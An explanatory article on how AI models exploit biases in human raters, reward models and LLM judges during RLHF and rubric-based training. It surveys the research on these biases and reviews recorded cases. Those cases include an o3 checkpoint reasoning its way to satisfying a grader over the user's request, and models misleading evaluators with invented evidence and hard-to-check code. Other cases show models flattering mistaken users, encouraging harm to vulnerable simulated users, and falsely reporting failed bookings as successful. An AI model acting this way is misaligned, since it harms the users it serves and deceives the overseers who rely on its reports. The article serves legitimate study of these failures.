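# How AI models exploit the biases of their raters, and how this is detected

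## How a rater's bias becomes a way to earn a higher score

Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two broad stages. First they train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Then the model writes responses, a rater scores them, and further training makes the kinds of response that scored highly more frequent. Similar scores determine how finished models rank on public leaderboards.

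The rater can be a person, a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model is a language model that developers train on records of people's choices to score responses, while an LLM judge is one they prompt to grade or compare responses. All three kinds of rater have biases, meaning they consistently prefer some feature that does not make a response better, such as agreement with the user, a confident tone or heavy formatting. Training on biased scores can therefore push a model towards that feature instead of towards better work, which researchers call reward hacking.

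### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. With their help, the researchers assembled example answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. These pairs are called preference data.

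The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs. In the last step, the model in training, called the policy, wrote new responses to prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

A comparison records only which response won, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

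$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that raters will prefer it 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

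Bias enters when we use the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good responses and pick the one that agrees with the user 73% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put the agreeing response a full point ahead. Even a 55% preference puts it 0.2 points ahead. The fitting procedure can't separate the part of a preference that tracks quality from the part that doesn't, because the data record only which response the rater chose.

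Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in general. They also found that contractors who had supplied no training data liked the resulting model about as much as those who had. This is some evidence that the model didn't just learn the quirks of individual contractors, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned biases most raters share.

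Most RLHF training also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence on the right measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is than under the starting model. A response that is now ten times as likely contributes about 2.3. A larger $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure, because the KL penalty counts less against a higher score. Developers can apply similar pressure without any training by using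 best-of-N, which means drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The pressure then grows with N.

The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well. But it depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is the same for a shift towards flattering answers as for an equally large shift towards better ones.

### Judges and rubrics

Much recent training replaces the reward model with an LLM judge that scores responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the change: reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and they need large numbers of comparisons.

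In their method a strong language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer in view. A judge then marks each criterion as met ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$), and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A rubric might have one essential criterion with weight 1.0, one important criterion with weight 0.7 and one optional criterion with weight 0.3. A response that misses only the important criterion earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. In the variant that worked best, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single grade from 1 to 10.

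Training with this variant improved results on a benchmark of medical conversations by up to 31% in relative terms, compared with training on a judge's grades without a rubric. But the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so its biases could have raised both. The smaller gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is more reliable evidence, because those answers are either right or wrong.

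Rubrics leave less room for bias, but they don't remove it. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Two of its criteria are that the response names exactly five artifacts, which anyone can check, and that it "conveys a sense of intrigue", which judges have to decide by taste.

The wording of a rubric can also introduce bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then used those criteria to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. After 1,000 steps, rubrics that stressed the value produced 2.95 percentage points more unwarranted agreement with users than rubrics that played it down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they drew values at random,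 unwarranted agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum of three terms, and the same sum describes people and reward models well enough:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

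The score on the left is the proxy reward, the number that training raises. True quality is the true reward, which developers want the score to measure. Noise varies from one grading to the next and mostly cancels out over many gradings, so it gives the policy no consistent direction to move in. Bias shifts the score the same way every time, so its effect accumulates.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while data from AI raters is the reverse. If that is right, an LLM judge gives less noisy scores than human raters do, but a model can also exploit the judge's biases more reliably.

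A rater's bias can make a worse answer win, as in this invented example. A user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks which government buildings to visit there. One response explains that the capital is Canberra and suggests three buildings in that city. Another congratulates the user on choosing the capital and gives a neat bulleted list of buildings in Sydney. The list is somewhat useful, so its true quality isn't zero. The example assumes that the rater's preference for agreement and formatting adds 1.5 points to the second response's score and that the ratings have no noise.

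| Response | True quality | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Agrees with the user | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would choose the correction 69% of the time if they judged only quality, but 33% of the time with the bias included. A policy that moves from correcting to agreeing gains 0.7 points of proxy reward and loses 0.8 points of true quality.

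Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias term over training while average true quality stays level or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), cites a stricter definition under which true quality has to fall. Under either definition, a run in which quality and bias rise together doesn't yet count as reward hacking, even though the bias is already raising the policy's score. This mixed phase is common. According to Lambert, when a model is optimised too far, true quality typically rises with the proxy at first and later declines. Nobody observes true quality directly, so a rising score alone can't show which phase a run is in.

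The agreeing response in the example also shows sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants examined, and found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one.

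The words "at the expense of" limit that definition to agreement where the context called for correction or resistance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that agreement is often the right response, because the user's claim is true or the preference is theirs to have. Sycophancy and reward hacking can each occur without the other, because the first term describes a behaviour and the second describes a relation between behaviour and score.

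### What the model has to know

A biased score can change a model in ways that look alike in a single response and differ a good deal underneath.

In the simplest case, training reinforces a habit. The model writes several responses to each prompt (Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16). Some happen to agree with the user's mistake and score higher, so the training update makes similar responses more likely. The model can learn this habit without representing a rater or knowing that the rater is biased. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* with a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which a trained agent circled endlessly, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race.

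"Manipulation" is a misleading word for a habit of this kind because it implies a plan to influence somebody. An investigator who takes the word literally will search for hidden reasoning that need not exist. Worse, if they find none, they may conclude that the model is fine.

Training can also produce behaviour fitted to a particular rater or user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs up. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulative tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. This would barely show up in an average over all users, because even if every conversation with the vulnerable group went wrong, the overall failure rate would be only 2%.

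A model can tailor its behaviour to different users only if the conversation contains cues that distinguish them and its responses depend on those cues. The model doesn't need to know that anyone is scoring it, because a habit triggered by the same cues would produce the same responses. "Manipulation" is a fair description of what happens to the vulnerable user here, whatever the model's aims.

A difference in how a model answers different users does not alone show that a biased rater caused it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, with no scoring or training taking place at the time.

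Only a model that aims at the score itself acts on what it believes about its rater. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The model acts on this belief even if it is false.

One published example comes from a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a training run without safety training. A user asked for an odd number, but attached metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. In its written reasoning, the model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. The researchers hand-picked this transcript, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

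A model that exploits a grader's bias out of habit does so on prompts that resemble the ones where training rewarded it. If the model is instead aiming for a high score, it can exploit any bias it comes to believe its grader has, including biases it was never rewarded for exploiting in training. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing only what the model believes its grader rewards, which should change the behaviour if it serves that aim but not if it is just a habit.

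Højmark and colleagues add that the boundary is gradual, because a model can be more or less aware of a grader. The same model may follow habits in ordinary chat and reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, so a finding of either kind may not hold for other tasks.

Two related failures are often called reward hacking but do not involve rater bias. In the first, a program passes a faulty software test by exploiting a mistake in the specification. Shapira and colleagues classify rewards that favour wrong answers as specification mistakes when the score comes from a test or a proof checker. In the second, a model alters the scoring code, which changes the measurement itself and does not involve the rater's preferences.

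## Which biases human raters and model judges have

Researchers measure a rater's biases in two main ways. Some check which features are more common in the preferred responses in existing preference data. Others build counterfactual pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature, and count how often the rater picks the response with that feature. The first method uses realistic responses but can make a preference for quality look like a bias, since a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. The second method isolates the feature but doesn't measure how much quality a rater would give up to get it.

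### Agreement with the user

Research on sycophancy in human preference data largely starts from Sharma and colleagues. They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 then compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression related those features to the crowdworkers' choices:

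$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\right).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each fitted weight $\alpha_i$ shows how much feature $i$ shifts the choice when the other features are equal.

The features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and a 56% win rate corresponds to only 0.24 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Truthfulness also helped a response win, and it conflicts with agreement only when the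 user is wrong.

A second experiment tested that conflict. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they produced a persuasive sycophantic response, the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 scored it above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the model's bias towards agreement, because the bare correction gave no details and was not picked from many attempts. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, five per pair and without internet access, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

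Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since looked for the same preference in three datasets, using a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

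Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sorted the pairs by whether the user's claim was valid, which Sharma and colleagues' regression did not do. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the gap was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems right in general, but the Chatbot Arena figure is still a large reward for agreeing with people who are wrong. Because the datasets differ this much, an investigator needs to measure the bias in the data that trained the model in question.

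LLM judges can get the same preference from a rubric. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment, a rubric for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request for the rubric had not mentioned sycophancy.

### Length and formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the formatting preferences of people and GPT-4. They took the human preferences from about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's from its verdicts on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which it compares models' responses with its own. They also built 200 counterfactual pairs for each formatting feature by removing the feature from responses that had it, then asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge should pick each version about half the time.

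| Feature | People: preferred / rejected responses | GPT-4: preferred / rejected responses | GPT-4 Turbo's choice of the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 192 / 160 words | 325 / 239 words | not tested |
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 75.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 80.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 88.8% |
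| Emojis | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% | 86.8% |
| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% | 87.3% |

People and GPT-4 mostly have the same biases, but GPT-4's are usually stronger. The last column is easy to over-read because the two versions had the same content. A win rate of 89.5% would make bold text worth 2.1 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, but a judge that used bold text only to break ties would produce the same win rate. Zhang and colleagues did find cases in which formatting led GPT-4 to prefer worse content, but they didn't estimate how common these cases are. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model now.

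Raters' biases also seem to depend on how they make the judgment. Formatting preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 scored qualities such as helpfulness and honesty separately before the scores were combined into a verdict.

Human raters appear to prefer longer responses, but only modestly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred responses were slightly longer on average, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on the choice.

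Recent measurements of length bias in LLM judges disagree. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

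Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions with expert verdicts. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and its verdicts was below 0.011. The correlation for the uncontrolled summaries was about 0.25.

Newer judges can't explain the discrepancy, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. The task probably matters more. A longer summary covers more of the article, so it may be better, and shortening it removes content. A correlation near zero could also mean that judges prefer longer answers on some prompts and shorter ones on others. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that recent models have partly lost the preference for long answers, but unevenly across model families.

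### Confidence, polish and self-praise

The evidence that raters reward confidence is weaker. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) states that pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses, but it relies on earlier work for this claim. The affirmative tone in Zhang and colleagues' data is only a rough measure of confidence, since a response can sound affirmative without overstating how certain its claims are.

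Experts as well as crowdworkers can miss errors in a polished response. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that even experts sometimes judge citations by rules of thumb. A response can then gain credit for looking well sourced even if its sources don't support it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which raters sometimes scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

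A response praises itself when it explicitly commends its own quality, for instance in a closing line about how thoroughly it has met the request. Wang and colleagues planted a bias toward self-praise by having a second judge add a bonus to the score whenever it appeared. Their experiment shows how a policy responds to such a bonus, but not how large a bonus ordinary judges give. They cite several reports of self-praise and flattering tone emerging in real rubric-based training, so the bias probably exists without anyone planting it.

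### A judge's own answers

LLM judges often favour answers that they or closely related models wrote. A judge's high score for its own answer doesn't prove this bias, because the answer may be good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank an answer to a medical question gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from outside judges.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or passing a unit test for code. They looked only at criteria that a response had failed and counted how often a judge passed it anyway. They then divided the judge's rate of such errors on its own responses by its rate on responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

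On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, most judges had ratios clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy does not prevent the bias. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions, the ratios ran from about 1.0 to 1.5, and only two were statistically significant.

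Subjective criteria have no settled answer, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. Two Llama 4 models instead passed their own failures less often than other models' failures. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria about accuracy. In a separate comparison of judging methods on IFEval, self-preference was far stronger when judges chose between two responses than when they used a rubric.

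Some self-preference may arise because the judge can't solve the problem, so it misses an error in its own answer that it would also miss in another model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much self-preference occurred where the judge's own answer was better, and that the harmful kind persisted particularly where the judge did badly on the task. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for the judge's inability by taking questions it had failed and comparing its verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

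Self-preference also varies by task. Zarei and colleagues found none overall when GPT-OSS-120B judged news summaries, although the same model had a ratio of 6 on code.

### Order

A model judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first. Zarei and colleagues showed judges each pair of length-controlled summaries in both orders and required them to pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the order-dependent verdicts mostly favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1's, for example, favoured the second summary 3.6 to 1 when the article came after the summaries, and the first summary 52 to 1 when the article came before them.

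Norman and colleagues had judges compare each pair of responses in both orders, and measured how far the win rate of the response shown first differed from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Preferences for the first and second slots cancel out in this measure. If a judge picks the first slot both times on a share $f_1$ of pairs and the second slot both times on a share $f_2$, the measure equals $|f_1-f_2|/2$, ignoring ties. So 0.192 means that the verdict depended on order for at least 38% of pairs, while 0.002 could mean that it did so for almost none, or for many pairs split almost evenly between the two slots.

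Repeating a question does not reveal a judge's order bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, with reliability above 0.95, but still had two of the largest order biases. Agreement with people does not rule out the bias either. On MT-Bench, a judge that matches human verdicts 85% of the time scores only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

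A low figure on one task also may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a mild 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a benchmark of summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order of the responses in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of these it chose whichever response came second.

Position effects also arise in rubric-based judging, because a rubric itself has an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that these effects changed the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts.

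Order bias differs from the other biases here because a policy can't control which slot its response will occupy. Randomising the order turns most of the bias into noise. The bias matters more to an investigator using an LLM judge for measurement, who should run every comparison in both orders.

### Why raters have these biases

Raters may prefer a response that agrees with a mistaken user for two reasons. They may see the mistake and still choose the gentler response, out of politeness or because they consider tact part of being helpful. Or they may hold the same false belief and choose the response that looks correct to them. Chatbot Arena votes can't be used to separate the two reasons, because the rater is the user. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers had instructions to choose as if they had written the request, which also makes the reasons harder to separate.

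The misconception experiment comes closer to isolating shared belief. Its crowdworkers judged answers addressed to someone else and couldn't look up the facts. They also did worse on more plausible misconceptions, meaning those Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. Politeness shouldn't depend much on plausibility, so these errors look more like the result of shared beliefs or persuasive arguments. The cause matters because access to fact-checking could help a rater who is misinformed but not one who is being polite. Asking raters beforehand whether they believe the user's claim would help distinguish misinformed raters from polite ones.

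Raters prefer answers that are long, polished or apparently well sourced because these qualities are visible at once, while checking an answer takes time and knowledge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* adds that many labelling instructions leave the criteria vague, especially for experts, and rely on the reward model to infer what matters.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters may have no preference to report. Decades of behavioural research show that people sometimes answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from cues in the wording. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings were skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13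 points out of 100. The remaining raters may differ from the others in more than consistency, so the new averages aren't necessarily correct.

Working conditions may also bias raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. They have no data from preference raters. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and their numbers are illustrative. If strained raters supplied a fifth of the labels and were 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating response, an even split would become 53% in favor of that response, which corresponds to 0.12 points of reward. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not average out this bias. The most direct test would be to check whether preference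 for validation rises with exposure to distressing material, but this requires rater-level records that outsiders can't get.

The biases of LLM judges need different explanations from those of human raters. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests that LLM judges in effect rate a text by the probability they assign to it, which would favour their own writing and that of closely related models. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to recognise its own output.

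Zarei and colleagues propose that the order of the answers decides the verdict when a judge can't find a difference in quality. Their evidence is indirect. Answers in pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more similar to each other than answers in pairs with stable ones (0.876 against 0.868 on a measure of textual similarity), so similarity alone does not predict when order decides the verdict. But allowing a verdict of "equal" and making the judge reflect on each criterion reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%, as one would expect if their explanation is right.

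### What counts as sycophancy

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, argue that the field has not been measuring sycophancy, which ordinarily means insincere flattery aimed at winning approval. The studies they reviewed give a model a user's persona, ask it "Are you sure?", insert misleading keywords or images, or have another model grade its responses. None measured whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues would call the behavior these tests detect "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

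The objection applies most strongly to the "Are you sure?" test. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged this way. It could have been deferring to the user, but a model with unstable answers might behave much the same.

People's perceptions are a poor test of whether a model is sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. People may not notice flattery when it works on them. Studying perceptions helps explain why people reward sycophantic responses, but someone has to assess separately, given the claim and the context, whether a response sacrificed accuracy or sound judgment.

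Bhattacharjee and colleagues classify the user's claim before grading the response, with separate categories for contested claims, religious or moral values, and personal experience. Their automated grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. This method handles easy cases well, but whether a model should push back on a contested moral view is partly a question of values, and reasonable labellers will sometimes disagree about it.

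Length and formatting can also make a response better, so a rater who prefers them isn't necessarily biased. A numbered list makes instructions easier to follow, and a longer summary may include a finding that the shorter one left out. An investigator who counts every such preference as bias will penalise thorough, readable answers. More reliable evidence comes from questions with a known right answer, where a rater chose a longer or more heavily formatted response that was wrong.

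## Recorded cases of models exploiting their raters

The best-documented cases include two experiments from 2024 and two product releases from April 2025. Biased ratings and ordinary training or selection are enough to explain all four, and there is little sign that a model was reasoning about its score. Evidence of such reasoning comes from newer models, mostly in coding tasks, and much of it relies on inference.

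### Wrong answers that people approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF improves a model's answers or only makes its mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the automatic tests for that problem, an average of 34 per problem.

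The researchers used two small models, Llama 2 7B for the passages and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs. They trained one version of Llama 2 against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This is roughly how people check code in a hurry. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The test-based reward correlated with human ratings (0.59) nearly as well as human raters' scores correlated with each other (0.63).

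People then judged responses from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before / after | Share of wrong responses approved, before / after |
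|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the responses were correct. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers about passages, which is worse than guessing. Evaluators didn't make less effort after training, since they used the full three minutes on the passage questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

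The evaluators tended to trust arguments that were consistent and cited evidence, and programs that passed a few simple tests. RLHF produced more of both. The starting model sometimes switched sides partway through an argument, while the trained model stuck to its answer and supported it with invented figures or selective quotations. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of them, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

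These results are consistent with a learned habit, because the models had no information about the evaluators, and a program that passes the two easiest benchmark tests will often also pass the easy tests that people write. Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for actual correctness during training. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

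The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Similar probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. The probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. Detectors that work on deliberately trained flaws may therefore miss flaws that training produces unintentionally.

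### Doubts about the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute that this was realistic RLHF. They examined the code and reran the passage experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model.

The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage. Neither the model nor the reward models could reliably identify the right answer, so a more persuasive argument was almost the only way to earn a higher score. In the reruns, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

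Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, the opposite of the original result.

The paper attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. But in a run that removed the information again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing passages explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the drop in accuracy under the original set-up must also have depended on the older model or the prompting. The extra run counts as reward hacking only if the definition doesn't require true quality to fall.

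According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team indicated that the reward models' limits were deliberate, because human evaluators also work with limited information. Many raters do, but the original paper didn't mention these limits, and the evaluators in its human study could see the passage.

The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment. That experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and held programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may itself have encouraged dense code. They accept the general risk and write that it has already materialised in products trained on user feedback.

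The measured rise in evaluators' errors is still valid, because people did approve more of these models' wrong answers after training. But the critique undermines the inference that standard RLHF has an effect this large, since developers would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. An investigator who finds a rater approving wrong answers should first check whether the rater and the model had the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

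### Simulated users and selective harm

Williams and Carroll studied training on feedback from users instead of outside evaluators. They trained Llama 3 8B in four settings on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that played the users. In one setting, which used conversations resembling therapy, they found that a model can single out a vulnerable 2% of users.

In the therapy setting, vulnerable users rewarded encouragement to do something harmful that they already wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Each prompt described the user, implying that vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others could make their own decisions. After training, the model encouraged the vulnerable users and gave the others appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

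In the booking setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that none of them could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

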